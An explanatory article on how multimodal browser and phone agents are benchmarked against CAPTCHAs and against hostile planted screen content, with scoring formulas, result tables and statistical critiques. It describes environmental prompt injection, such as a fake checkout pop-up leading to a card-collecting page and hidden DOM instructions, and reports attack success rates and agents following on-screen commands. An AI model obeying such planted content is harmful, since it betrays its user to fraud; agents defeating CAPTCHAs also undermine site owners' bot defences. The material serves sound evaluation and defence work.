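# CAPTCHAs and hostile screen content as tests of multimodal AI agents

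## What do the two kinds of test ask of an agent?

A multimodal agent is a system in which a model that reads text and images operates a browser, desktop or phone, choosing one action after another until it finishes a task. Researchers also call these systems graphical user interface (GUI) agents or computer-use agents. OpenAI and Anthropic offer developers models that can work this way.

Two kinds of benchmark, or fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, test how multimodal agents handle screens designed to obstruct or mislead them. One kind uses CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that website owners use to keep software out. In the other, researchers plant content on the screen to draw the agent away from its user's request. Both produce a percentage, but they measure very different things, and neither percentage should be read as a measure of whether agents are ready for the open web. The difference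 is clearest in what an agent does at each step.

### One turn of the loop

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes a five-step process. The developer's software sends the model a task, reads the list of actions the model returns, carries them out in order, and sends back a new screenshot. The cycle repeats until the model returns no more actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent guide for its Claude models, calls this cycle the "agent loop".

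The agent framework, or harness, is the software around the model. OpenAI compares it to hands on the keyboard and mouse. The model outputs an action, such as a click at a pair of coordinates, and the framework performs it in the browser. The other actions on OpenAI's list are scrolling, typing, pressing keys, dragging, moving the mouse, waiting, and requesting a new screenshot. Anthropic's list has 17 entries, including a zoom for small text and separate actions for pressing and releasing the mouse button, which allow drags more complicated than a straight line.

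An agent can correctly decide to press the login button and still click in the wrong place. Researchers call linking an instruction or a recognised object to the right place on the screen "grounding". Coordinates are a common source of errors. Anthropic's coordinates are pixel positions in the screenshot, so a developer who shrinks the screenshot before sending it has to scale the coordinates back up, or the clicks will miss.

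Some frameworks give the model a page's document object model (DOM) as well as a screenshot. The DOM is the tree of text, buttons, links and fields from which the browser draws the page. OpenAI supports a set-up in which the model writes short scripts that inspect the DOM, and Anthropic has a separate browser tool that reads and acts on the page directly. This access means the model has to search the screenshot less, but it also exposes the model to text that the browser never displays. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, found that Microsoft's Bing Chat, reading a page from the sidebar of the Edge browser, picked up instructions that were invisible to the person looking at the same page. Attackers mostly can't hide text this way on phones. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileProbe*, point out that Android isolates apps from one another, so an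 ordinary outsider can't insert invisible elements into someone else's app and has to use content that shows on the screen.

The model can't see the screen between screenshots. Both companies let it return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot. If a window pops up after the click, the typing goes ahead anyway. Anthropic therefore advises developers who want a person to approve consequential actions to check before each action rather than once per batch. It also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result.

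Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, a CAPTCHA benchmark, write one complete run as

$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$$

where each $o$ is an observation (a screenshot, say) and each $a$ is the action the agent takes next, on the basis of everything it has observed and done so far. Both kinds of test fit this notation.

### A ticket, a puzzle and a pop-up

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy two tickets for a concert on Saturday. The agent opens the ticket seller's site, finds the concert and clicks the login button. The next screenshot shows a picture with a piece missing and a slider that moves the piece.

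A CAPTCHA is a challenge, meant to be easy for people and hard for software, that must be passed before a protected action. In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues defined it as a program that generates and grades tests that most humans can pass but current computer programs can't. One of their examples of the need for it was a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own schools, and each school finished with more than 21,000 votes while no other reached 1,000.

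In their formal definition, a test is an $(\alpha, \beta, \eta)$-CAPTCHA if at least a share $\alpha$ of people pass it with probability above $\beta$, and if any program that passes it with probability above $\eta$ would yield a solution to a hard AI problem. "Hard" means that no current program solves the problem and that AI researchers agree it is difficult. A type of puzzle therefore stops being a CAPTCHA in this strict sense once programs can solve it, even if login pages still use it.

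Song and colleagues describe a site that shows a puzzle before search, login, signup or checkout only when the traffic resembles that of a crawler, a program that collects pages in bulk. The puzzle is meant to stop fake accounts, scraping, spam and the abuse of promotions. Whether the ticket-buying agent gets a puzzle may therefore depend on how it browses.

To solve a slider CAPTCHA, the model has to find the piece and the gap, work out the distance between them and return the start and end points of a drag. The framework performs the drag, and the next screenshot shows whether the piece fits. The usual score is Pass@1, the share of puzzles the agent solves at the first attempt. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported 93.3% for people and 40.0% for the best agent at the time.

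How much protection a given Pass@1 leaves depends on the rules of the site. If an agent solves 40% of puzzles and each attempt is independent of the last, three tries get it through 78% of the time. A site owner can also push the other way and demand several correct answers in a row. By the arithmetic of von Ahn and colleagues, a program that passes one puzzle in ten passes two in succession only once in a hundred. (Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that can't do sliders will keep failing at sliders.)

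The agent logs in, picks the seats and reaches the checkout, where a window opens over the payment form. An outsider put the window there and made it look like a notice from the ticket seller about a problem with the order. Its button leads to a page that collects card details.

In environmental injection, someone places content in what the agent sees to make it act against its user's wishes. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Android apps, adds the condition that the attacker does not change the user's request or the developer's standing instructions to the model. Besides pop-ups, *GhostEI-Bench* (2025) lists notifications and advertisements, and *ANGLER* (2026) includes banners beside the normal interface and text inside ordinary page content, such as a forum post or a support message.

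In the notation of Jin and colleagues, the attacker changes a single screen, at step $k$, from $s_k$ to

$$\tilde{s}_k = s_k \oplus \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the planted content and $\oplus$ means drawing it onto the screen. The attacker does nothing more after that. Whatever goes wrong later follows from the action the agent takes in response to the altered screen.

Environmental injection is a type of indirect prompt injection, an attack in which instructions reach a model through material it reads rather than from its user. Greshake and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023, when researchers still mostly assumed that an attacker would type to the model directly. They showed that an attacker could plant instructions in a web page or an email and wait for someone else's model to retrieve them. Indirect prompt injection also includes attacks on systems that never look at a screen, such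 as email assistants and code-completion tools. Jin and colleagues treat environmental injection as the form it takes in graphical interfaces.

Papers use the two terms differently. The survey *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) treats them as near-synonyms, while *ANGLER* uses "indirect prompt injection" only for text in ordinary page content and counts pop-ups separately. A figure for "indirect prompt injection" in one paper may therefore include attacks that another paper calls something else.

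The attack is possible because the agent can't do its job without reading the page. The price, the seat numbers and the false notice all arrive in the same screenshot. OpenAI tells developers to count only direct instructions from the user as permission, however urgent the text on the screen looks. Testing is needed to find out whether a model follows this rule. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

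The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack achieved its stated effect. What counts as a trial, and as the effect, differs from one benchmark to another. Chen and colleagues use

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{att}}}{N_{\text{total}} - N_{\text{rf}}}$$

where $N_{\text{att}}$ is the number of runs in which the agent carried out the attack wholly or in part, and $N_{\text{rf}}$ is the number in which it never got as far as the planted content. The subtraction matters a good deal. MAI-UI-8B, a model specialised for graphical interfaces, failed to reach the planted content in 53 of 142 tasks and went along with the attack in 36 of the other 89, a rate of 40.4%. Divide by all 142 instead and the same behaviour comes out at 25%.

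### Two senses of "robust"

Luo and colleagues present CAPTCHAs as a test of an agent's robustness, and Chen and colleagues use the same word for resistance to planted content. An agent facing a CAPTCHA at a login page is robust if it finishes the task despite the difficulty, while an agent facing planted content at a checkout is robust if it refuses to let an adversary divert the task.

The two kinds of test can reward opposite behavior. A CAPTCHA is a third party's interruption, with an instruction the user never gave, and the agent has to obey it to continue. A model that obeys every overlay would do well on a CAPTCHA at login but badly on a false notice at checkout, while a model that ignores every overlay is safe from the false notice but never gets past the CAPTCHA to buy a ticket. The user needs an agent that can tell which interruptions are part of the task, and neither Pass@1 nor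 the attack success rate measures that on its own.

Skill at finishing tasks can even make an agent look worse on tests of hostile screen content. Of the six agents that Chen and colleagues compared, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the planted content most often, missing it in only 12 of 142 tasks, and it also had the highest attack success rate, 66.9%. MAI-UI-8B missed the content most often and had the lowest attack success rate. Chen and colleagues suspect that the specialised models' lower rates partly reflect weaker execution. Six agents are too few to establish a rule, but their suspicion is reasonable because carrying out an attack also takes some competence.

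An agent can resist an attack and still fail the user's task, for example by freezing in front of a pop-up, so a low attack success rate does not show that the agent completed the task. In 11 of its 89 scorable runs, MAI-UI-8B did what neither the attacker nor the user wanted. Chen and colleagues therefore also report how often the agent resisted the attack and completed the original task, which for MAI-UI-8B was 47.2%.

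The two scores also differ in whether a high value is good, and for CAPTCHAs that depends on whose interests one considers. A high Pass@1 is good for the agent's user, who gets past the login without having to step in. It is bad for the ticket seller, whose defence let software through, and possibly for other fans, if the user is a reseller with a thousand agents. Von Ahn and colleagues took a researcher's view when they called their invention a "win-win situation", in which either a CAPTCHA separates people from programs or somebody breaks it and thereby solves a useful AI problem. A high attack success rate is easier to judge, since it is bad for the user and good only for the attacker. Plotting both scores on one axis labelled "robustness" would require inverting one of them, and would still leave out the website owner's interest.

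### Why ordinary benchmarks leave both out

Most tests of web agents leave out both CAPTCHAs and hostile pop-ups, more to keep measurements reliable than by oversight. *ScaleCUA* (2025) divides web benchmarks into those that use real websites and those that run copies on the researchers' own machines. *WebArena* (2023), which pioneered the copies, cites CAPTCHAs and unpredictable changes to the content and configuration of live sites as reasons for using them. Any of these can spoil a comparison between an agent tested in March and another tested in October. *WebAnything* (2026), which builds such copies automatically, gives similar reasons, namely that on the live web it is hard to start every run from the same state, repeat a run, or keep the agent's mistakes from affecting other people.

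A private copy of a website needs no CAPTCHA and attracts no attackers. Nobody buys a deceptive advertisement on a shop that only researchers visit, so hostile content appears there only if someone adds it on purpose. Chen and colleagues similarly complain that Android benchmarks mostly measure what agents can do, not what an attacker could mislead them into doing.

Benchmarks on live sites can't avoid CAPTCHAs so easily. The widely used WebVoyager was meant to exclude sites that show them, but according to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), some of its sites, including Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary, now do so intermittently. Some research teams count the resulting blocks as failures and others don't report them. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live sites, *Avenir-Web* (2026) made no attempt to get around such defences, and in its most successful run they blocked 31 tasks before the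 agent could act. *Back to Basics* (2026) removes nine blocked sites from the same benchmark, leaving 280 tasks, and spaces out its visits because bot checks became more frequent as requests from one address increased. The removal raised the success rate only from 25.7% to 26.1% in the one configuration with results for both versions, where the agent failed most of the tasks anyway. If an agent could complete nearly all the other tasks, being blocked from a tenth of the total would be the main limit on its score.

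Researchers disagree about whether omitting CAPTCHAs is a fault. Luo and colleagues argue that it gives a misleading impression of competence, because the puzzles guard the ticketing, shopping and login pages where people would most want an agent's help. *Emergence WebVoyager* argues that expecting agents to bypass them on their own is unrealistic and ethically problematic. Both positions allow a test of shopping skill to leave CAPTCHAs out, provided that nobody quotes the result as the share of real errands an agent can complete.

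## How is a CAPTCHA benchmark built and scored?

Luo and colleagues turned to CAPTCHAs when a shopping agent they were building kept getting stuck at login or checkout. It would refresh the page, fail the puzzle and try again, according to *CAPTCHAs aren’t just annoying, they’re a reality check for AI agents* (2025), an article from their university, MBZUAI. In May 2025 they released Open CaptchaWorld, a set of 225 puzzles of 20 types that an agent has to solve on a live web page. The work later appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *CAPTCHAARENA* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a much larger collection of puzzles for training agents, adopted Open CaptchaWorld's 20 types.

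### From picture to score

The companies that sell CAPTCHAs don't publish their puzzles, so Luo and colleagues made their own, taking ideas from Google's reCAPTCHA and Arkose Labs' MatchKey. The solver might have to add up dice, rotate an object to match a reference, click icons in a given order, or hold a button down until a timer runs out. The researchers left out distorted text and plain image labelling because simple image classifiers can already solve those. The benchmark therefore covers puzzles chosen because they are hard for software, not the mix people meet while browsing.

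Human designers drew some of the pictures and OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the rest, with at least ten variants of each type. The team then wrote the instructions, built the sliders and buttons, added wrong options, and checked that each puzzle had a single solution. Finally, people solved the puzzles and recorded the answers. This last step is especially important for generated pictures, because they may not match the request, and an answer key copied from the request could then be wrong. Zhang and colleagues, who used a newer image generator, give the example of asking for dice that add up to 23 and getting dice with a different total.

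Luo and colleagues connected each model to Browser-Use, an agent framework for operating a web browser. They gave the agent the page's address and told it to solve as many puzzles as it could, without showing it any worked examples. Each attempt ends when the agent presses the submit button.

The choice of framework affects the score. Zhang and colleagues point out that Browser-Use often acts on numbered page elements, such as "button 4", rather than on screen coordinates. This works well for buttons but badly when the whole picture is one element and the right answer is a particular spot inside it. They cite MirrorCAPTCHA, another CAPTCHA benchmark, on which every Browser-Use agent scored zero on 6 of the 18 CAPTCHA types. These zeros may reflect the framework more than the model.

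Only the outcome counts towards the score. The results file for Open CaptchaWorld's *CAPTCHAv2 Leaderboard*, a later prototype from the same project, records the submitted answer, the correct answer and the time taken, but not the clicks and drags. Without that record, trace validation is impossible. Trace validation accepts a correct answer only if the recorded actions show a valid way of reaching it, but even this wouldn't catch every shortcut. On an object-matching puzzle, Luo and colleagues saw OpenAI's o3 read the image filenames and the page's text instead of looking at the pictures, and it failed. If a filename had given away the answer, o3 would have passed with the same clicks as a solver that looked at the pictures.

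### CAPTCHA Reasoning Depth

Luo and colleagues also wanted a measure of difficulty that would apply equally to sliders, picture grids and sums. They define CAPTCHA Reasoning Depth as the smallest number of elementary steps needed to reach the solution, where a step is one act of interpreting the picture, planning, or operating the page:

$$D(T) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[s_i \in \mathcal{S}_T]$$

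Here $T$ is the puzzle, $\mathcal{S}_T$ is the set of steps it requires, and each $s_i$ is one of 31 steps on a checklist, such as counting the objects in a scene, memorising a short cue or dragging one piece. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the puzzle requires that step and 0 if it doesn't. If the solver has to click on a fox, the puzzle has a depth of 2, because finding the fox and clicking on it are separate steps.

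People solved a sample of the puzzles while describing each step, and the team averaged their step counts. The mean was 2.94 with a standard deviation of 0.92, so a typical puzzle takes two to four steps. The Open CaptchaWorld platform shows this measure as a rating of one to five stars for each puzzle type.

The step count depends heavily on what the solver treats as one step. In one puzzle, a small reference picture showed a duck, an umbrella, a key and a tree, and the solver had to click those icons in that order in a larger picture. A person counted three steps: reading the order, finding and clicking the icons, and submitting the answer. For the same type of puzzle, o3's account had five: recognise the icons, memorise their order, plan the clicks, make them, and check how the page responds. (Luo and colleagues present these as two accounts of one puzzle, but the icons in o3's account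 are a light bulb, a ball, a briefcase and a globe.) Someone who counted every mouse click as a step would have five from the clicks alone, four for the icons and one for the submit button.

Luo and colleagues attribute the higher counts to overthinking. People have seen many such puzzles and combine the familiar parts. A model starts each conversation afresh and tends to treat every instruction and page element as equally important. According to MBZUAI, the extra steps also give the model more opportunities to go wrong.

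The depth estimates are weak evidence for that, though it may be true. The models received a prompt to estimate how many steps *a human* would need, with an instruction not to count the checklist items rigidly. Their answers show how a model breaks down a puzzle when asked, which may differ from what it does when it tries to solve one.

The number of steps also seems to be a poor guide to what agents find hard. Zhang and colleagues counted the actions in a reference solution for their own versions of the 20 types. Geometry Click, which asks for a click on a particular shape, takes one action, and Place Dot, which asks for a dot at the end of a path, takes two. Image Recognition, which asks for every picture that fits a description, takes about four. In the 2025 test of Open CaptchaWorld, none of the nine models solved Geometry Click or Place Dot, while six solved Image Recognition. The comparison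 is rough because the number of actions doesn't measure reasoning depth and the puzzles differ. Still, it suggests that those agents found clicking the right spot once harder than completing several easy actions in a row.

### The results of May 2025

None of the nine models, all of which newer ones have since replaced, came near the 93.3% that people scored:

| Model in Browser-Use | Pass@1 | Types solved at least once | Cost of a run |
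|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0% | 7 | $66.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.0% | 5 | $16.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 5 | $18.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.0% | 4 | $18.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0% | 2 | $7.30 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.0% | 4 | $9.30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.0% | 2 | $21.90 |
| GPT-4o | 5.7% | 4 | $25.80 |
| o1 | 5.0% | 5 | $94.60 |

The third column counts the ticks in a separate table, where Luo and colleagues mark each CAPTCHA type that a model solved at least once. All nine models solved Select Animal, and none solved Dice Count, Geometry Click, Slide Puzzle, Coordinates, Place Dot, Connect Icon, Click Order, Misleading Click or Pick Area.

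The costs are for a full sequence of puzzles. If a sequence is 20 puzzles, o3 cost about $3.30 per attempt and $8.30 per success, and DeepSeek-V3 cost about $1.80 per success. Those prices made both models unattractive for creating fake accounts in bulk, but a person who wants concert tickets might well pay $8.30 to get past one login page.

### How precise is 40%?

Each run includes exactly one puzzle of each type, so a 40% score on one run means o3 solved 8 of 20 puzzles. The other 205 puzzles in the collection don't make that score more precise.

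Suppose that o3 has some underlying success rate $p$. The exact 95% interval runs from the lowest $p$ at which 8 or more successes would still occur 2.5% of the time to the highest $p$ at which 8 or fewer would:

$$\sum_{k=8}^{20}\binom{20}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{20-k}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{20}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{20-k}=0.025$$

The solutions are $p_L \approx 0.19$ and $p_U \approx 0.64$, so a score of 8 out of 20 is compatible with a true solve rate on such puzzles of anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

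Even at 64%, agents would still be far below people's 93.3%, but most of the ranking among the agents could be due to chance. Although o3 solved three more puzzles than GPT-4.1, two equally good agents that solved 13 of 40 puzzles between them would differ by at least three about half the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between o3, which solved eight puzzles, and o1, which solved one. Equally good agents would differ by that much only about one time in fifty.

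This calculation wrongly assumes that the 20 puzzles are independent and equally likely to be solved. An agent that always finds the animal and always fails the slider will get similar totals every time, so repeated runs of o3 would probably vary less than the interval implies. As an estimate of how o3 would do on CAPTCHAs in general, the interval is more likely too narrow, because Luo and colleagues chose the 20 types by hand and left out the easy ones.

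The scores near the bottom of the table may be no better than guessing. In Zhang and colleagues' versions, seven of the 20 types ask the solver to pick one candidate out of five, six or eight, and Select Animal has six cells. An agent that could work the buttons but chose at random would get about 1.5 of those eight types right on average, which alone is 7% of a run. If Open CaptchaWorld has similar numbers of options, o1's 5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 10% are about what random guessing would score.

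### Numbers that don't add up

GPT-4o's 5.7% can't come from a single run of 20 puzzles, because every score would then be a multiple of 5%, as the other eight models' scores are. It doesn't fit one pass through the whole collection either, since the closest possible score is 13 out of 225, which rounds to 5.8%. It would take at least seven complete runs to produce 5.7%, with 8 successes in 140 attempts. Luo and colleagues don't explain the figure in the May 2025 version. The human score of 93.3% isn't a multiple of 5% either, probably because several people took the test. Three people solving 56 of 60 puzzles between them would average 93.3%, but 210 correct answers out of 225 would give the same score.

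The table of ticks is a bigger problem. If a run shows each CAPTCHA type once, a model's score should equal its number of ticks divided by 20, but this holds for only four of the nine models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). A tick means that the model solved at least one instance of the type, so extra attempts that didn't count towards Pass@1 could explain why some models have too many ticks. For example, o1 has five ticks but a score equivalent to one. Extra attempts can't explain why o3 has seven ticks when its score requires eight, or why DeepSeek-V3 has two when its score requires four.

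The text doesn't match the ticks either. It lists Hold Button and Path Finder among the types that no model solved, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a tick for Hold Button, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o each have one for Path Finder. It also lists Object Match among the types that o3 solves consistently, yet uses it as the example of o3 following a misguided strategy.

None of this changes the main result. If o3 had solved seven out of 20 instead of eight, its score would be 35%, still well below that of people. The NeurIPS abstract gives the same scores for o3 and for people. But claims that a particular model can or can't solve a particular type of puzzle deserve little weight, because they rest on very few attempts and on a table with errors in it. The collection has since grown to 463 puzzles, by Zhang and colleagues' count. More puzzles will make the scores more precise only if the agents attempt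 more than one of each type.

### Other ways to build the test

*CAPTURE* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) uses puzzles from 31 CAPTCHA vendors, sorted into 4 main types and 25 sub-types. Vendors' puzzles are closer to those on real login pages, but puzzles invented for a benchmark are easier to publish and change, and a model is less likely to have seen them in training. The models tested on *CAPTURE* did poorly, though a procedure that made a model look at each picture more carefully improved results by up to 69%. If changing how a picture is presented can make that much difference, a low score doesn't establish that the model lacks the ability to solve the puzzle.

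CAPTURE has 61,464 items, according to Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the benchmarks, but it tests models on pictures rather than having them operate a page. A model can do well on such a test and still fail in a browser because it drags the slider a little too far or never presses submit. But testing without a browser keeps the agent framework's failures out of the score, which Open CaptchaWorld can't do.

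*MCA-Bench* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tests which CAPTCHA designs can resist an attacker with a capable model. Its puzzles range from distorted text to sliders and logic questions. Wu, Xue and colleagues trained a separate specialist for each type of puzzle, all starting from the same model, which makes their scores hard to compare with Luo and colleagues'. The specialists' scores are relevant to site owners because a company that breaks CAPTCHAs for money will train such models. For users of a general shopping agent, a test like Open CaptchaWorld is more informative because it tests agents without first training them on the puzzles.

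The specialist models in MCA-Bench produce a structured answer, which can include a trace of the actions they would take. They don't execute those actions step by step in a live browser, so they get no feedback. An agent on a live page can see that the puzzle piece stopped short of the gap and move it further, if the page allows a second drag before submission. A model that plans the whole movement in advance must predict it correctly from a single view of the puzzle.

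*Reasoning under vision* (Python Song, Luke Tenyi Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAPTCHA-X, a benchmark of real-world puzzles. According to Zhang and colleagues, it has 1,839 puzzles that agents solve with low-level mouse and keyboard actions, and each puzzle is annotated with the reasoning and actions that lead to its solution. The puzzles are of seven types, fewer than in the other three benchmarks.

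Every benchmark with clicking puzzles also needs a rule for how close to the target a click must land. MCA-Bench grades a click against a bounding box, the rectangle drawn around the target. CAPTCHA-X uses hand-drawn regions. Zhang and colleagues object that both rules accept clicks that miss an irregularly shaped target. Even a circle fills only about 79% of its bounding box, and a triangle fills only half. For irregular targets, Zhang and colleagues store a pixel mask, a map of which pixels belong to the shape, and accept only clicks on those pixels. Where the target is a single point, they accept any click within a set distance of it.

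The distance allowed between a click and its target can decide whether an agent passes. MBZUAI reports that on Place Dot, the agent correctly worked out that the dot belonged at the end of a car's path but repeatedly clicked a few dozen pixels away. A large enough tolerance would have counted those clicks as correct. When two benchmarks report different scores for the same type of puzzle, the grading rule is one of the first things to compare.

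Scores also depend on whether a benchmark gives credit for partly correct answers, which real login pages rarely do. In a grid puzzle that asks for every picture with a bus, Zhang and colleagues require the selected set to match the answer exactly. An agent that judges each of nine pictures correctly 95% of the time, independently, gets the whole grid right only 63% of the time. Scoring each picture separately would give the same agent 95%.

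## How far have agents come on CAPTCHAs since 2025?

The May 2025 scores were out of date within nine months. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, February 2026, later at the machine-learning conference ICML) reported that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on their default reasoning settings, solved every Select Animal puzzle they attempted and 80 to 90% of the Bingo puzzles. Both puzzle types come from Open CaptchaWorld, built by largely the same team.

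The Select Animal result is weak evidence of progress, because all nine 2025 models had already solved at least one such puzzle. The Bingo result is stronger evidence. In Bingo, the solver has to swap two tiles to line up three identical icons. A board of nine tiles allows only 36 swaps, so an agent that reads the board correctly can check them all, then click two tiles and submit. Liu and colleagues conclude that puzzles that can be broken into short, checkable steps no longer keep agents out.

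A wider test by Zhang and colleagues in September 2026 gave more mixed results. They ran three commercial models on 4,000 new puzzles, 200 for each of Open CaptchaWorld's 20 types. The models saw only screenshots and controlled the mouse and keyboard without an agent framework. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 69.2%, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55.6% and GPT-5.4 solved 49.4%, compared with 94.1% for people. With this many puzzles, chance shifts an average by about 1.5 points either way, compared with more than 20 points for a single run of Open CaptchaWorld.

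The change is easiest to see in the nine types that no model solved in May 2025 (all figures are percentages):

| Type | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry Click | 92.0 | 79.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Connect Icon | 45.0 | 90.5 | 60.5 | 98.5 |
| Place Dot | 88.5 | 63.0 | 15.5 | 100.0 |
| Coordinates | 28.5 | 77.5 | 87.5 | 98.5 |
| Misleading Click | 23.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
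| Click Order | 81.5 | 62.0 | 58.0 | 97.5 |
| Slide Puzzle | 13.5 | 40.0 | 16.5 | 99.5 |
| Pick Area | 37.5 | 37.5 | 36.0 | 97.5 |
| Dice Count | 9.0 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 83.0 |

At least one model now solves more than 80% of the CAPTCHAs in six of the nine types. No single model does so in all six, and the models' strengths differ a great deal. Using the best of the three models for each type would give an average of about 74% over all 20 types, only five points more than Gemini 3.5 Flash alone.

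Bingo shows how much performance depends on the set-up. GPT-5.4 solved only 20% of Zhang and colleagues' Bingo puzzles, although its predecessor, GPT-5.2, had done well on older puzzles. It submitted an answer every time, so its failures were all wrong answers. The pictures were new, which may have mattered. GPT-5.4 also had to work from pixels alone, whereas Browser-Use, the framework in most of Liu and colleagues' tests, gives the model a list of page elements along with the screenshot.

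Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, the same month Open CaptchaWorld came out, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20%. Claude Sonnet 4's score of 55.6% on different puzzles, with a different way of controlling the page, suggests that some of the apparent progress since 2025 comes from those differences rather than from better models.

### Old models in a new framework

A re-test from October 2026 supports that suspicion. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaAgent*, put three of the 2025 models into a framework of their own and ran them on Open CaptchaWorld's original 225 puzzles. GPT-4.1 rose from 25.0% to 46.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25.0% to 46.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 20.0% to 45.8%. All three now beat the 40% that o3 scored in 2025, and the bill for model calls was slightly lower than before. (The framework is called CaptchaAgent. So is an unrelated model that Zhang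 and colleagues trained.)

The size of the gain is less certain than those decimals imply. Sun and colleagues say they ran the old framework for these three models, but their scores and costs for it match the 2025 table exactly, to the ten cents. If the figures do come from 2025, each is based on about 20 puzzles, and a score of 5 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 49%. Combined, the three old scores come to 14 out of 60, which puts the underlying rate between about 13% and 36%. The improvement is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than the reported 21 to 26 points. Sun and colleagues report single runs and acknowledge that they tested no newer models.

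Their framework still failed repeatedly on Dice Count, Place Dot and Click Order. GPT-5.4 solved most of Zhang and colleagues' Place Dot and Click Order puzzles without a framework, so newer models seem to have fixed those two problems, but neither newer models nor a better framework has fixed dice counting.

Training on the puzzles helps too. Zhang and colleagues' CaptchaAgent, a small model with 9 billion parameters, solved 11.4% of their test puzzles before training and 71.7% afterwards, slightly more than Gemini 3.5 Flash. It solved 51.0% of Open CaptchaWorld's puzzles, about 20 points lower, because their pictures and page layouts were different. The untrained model had solved 9.8% of those puzzles, so most of the improvement carried over.

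Leading models also score well above the 2025 results on other benchmarks from 2026. Song and colleagues, for instance, report 79.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the base tasks of HLL. None of these tests includes a commercial model released since September 2026. The newest commercial model in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 3.5 Flash, dates from May, so the scores may already understate what agents can do.

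### Puzzles designed against agents

Liu and colleagues responded to the failure of the older types by designing 27 new families of puzzle. Scripts generate 25 of the families, so a website could in principle serve a fresh puzzle to every visitor, and the other two consist of hand-made puzzles. The test set has 519 puzzles. Each family targets one or more of five weaknesses:

| Weakness | Example of a puzzle |
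|---|---|
| Reading the structure of a scene | Find the pictures that don't match an object's mirror image |
| Combining evidence over time | Count circles that are visible only through the motion of the dots around them |
| Getting an exact number right | Count the holes in a set of shapes |
| Keeping track of something no longer visible | Work out which cube a flat pattern folds into |
| Turning a decision into the right action | Click red dots as they appear, before time runs out |

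People solved 98.8% of a sample, in 31 seconds on average. The agents, all running in Browser-Use with their reasoning turned up, solved almost nothing:

| Model | Puzzles attempted | Puzzles solved | Average Pass@1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 135 | 8 | 5.9% | $3,122 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 519 | 14 | 3.2% | $6.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 135 | 4 | 3.0% | $224 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 519 | 6 | 1.3% | $50 |
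| Doubao-Seed-1.8 (ByteDance) | 519 | 6 | 1.3% | $27 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus (Alibaba) | 519 | 5 | 0.9% | $28 |

The numbers of puzzles solved are calculated from the percentages Liu and colleagues give for each puzzle family. The averages weight all families equally, so 14 solved out of 519 gives 3.2% rather than 2.7%.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted only 135 of the benchmark's puzzles, five from each family. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.2 sometimes taking up to an hour on a single step. GPT-5.2's score, the best on the benchmark, is therefore based on just eight solved puzzles, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 11%. The whole interval is far below the human score, but it is too wide to show that GPT-5.2 is better than Gemini 3 Flash.

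The small subset also could explain an apparent contradiction. Claude Opus 4.5 in Browser-Use scores 3.0% in the main results and 1.48% in a comparison of frameworks, or 4 and 2 puzzles out of 135. The settings may have differed, since the main results specify extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons longer before it answers, and the framework comparison doesn't mention it. But chance alone could explain the gap. If two runs of the same agent solved six puzzles between them, the split would be at least this uneven about two times in three.

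In the same comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 solved six puzzles in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's own agent product, and none in CrewAI, another agent framework. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the difference between six in Claude Cowork and two in Browser-Use could easily be. Among the frameworks that Liu and colleagues tried, switching frameworks changed the score by a few points at most, compared with more than 20 points for older models on the old puzzles.

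More reasoning brought small gains as well. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.6% on its minimal setting, 1.9% on low, 2.5% on medium and 3.2% on high, while its use of reasoning tokens (the text a model writes for itself before acting) rose from none to 18,500. Liu and colleagues describe the improvement as quickly saturating, but the figures don't quite support that, since going from medium to high added 0.7 points and going from low to medium added 0.6. The score was still very low on the high setting, despite having risen fivefold.

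Liu and colleagues also compared success with behaviour across the puzzle families. On the older types, agents did somewhat better where they took more steps and worse where they used more reasoning tokens. On the new types, success had almost no relationship to either measure, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that these puzzles demand something other than longer deliberation. But the weak relationship may only reflect how rarely the agent succeeded. Gemini 3 Flash, the model in this analysis, scored zero on 19 of the 27 families in the main results, which left little variation in its scores to correlate with steps or tokens.

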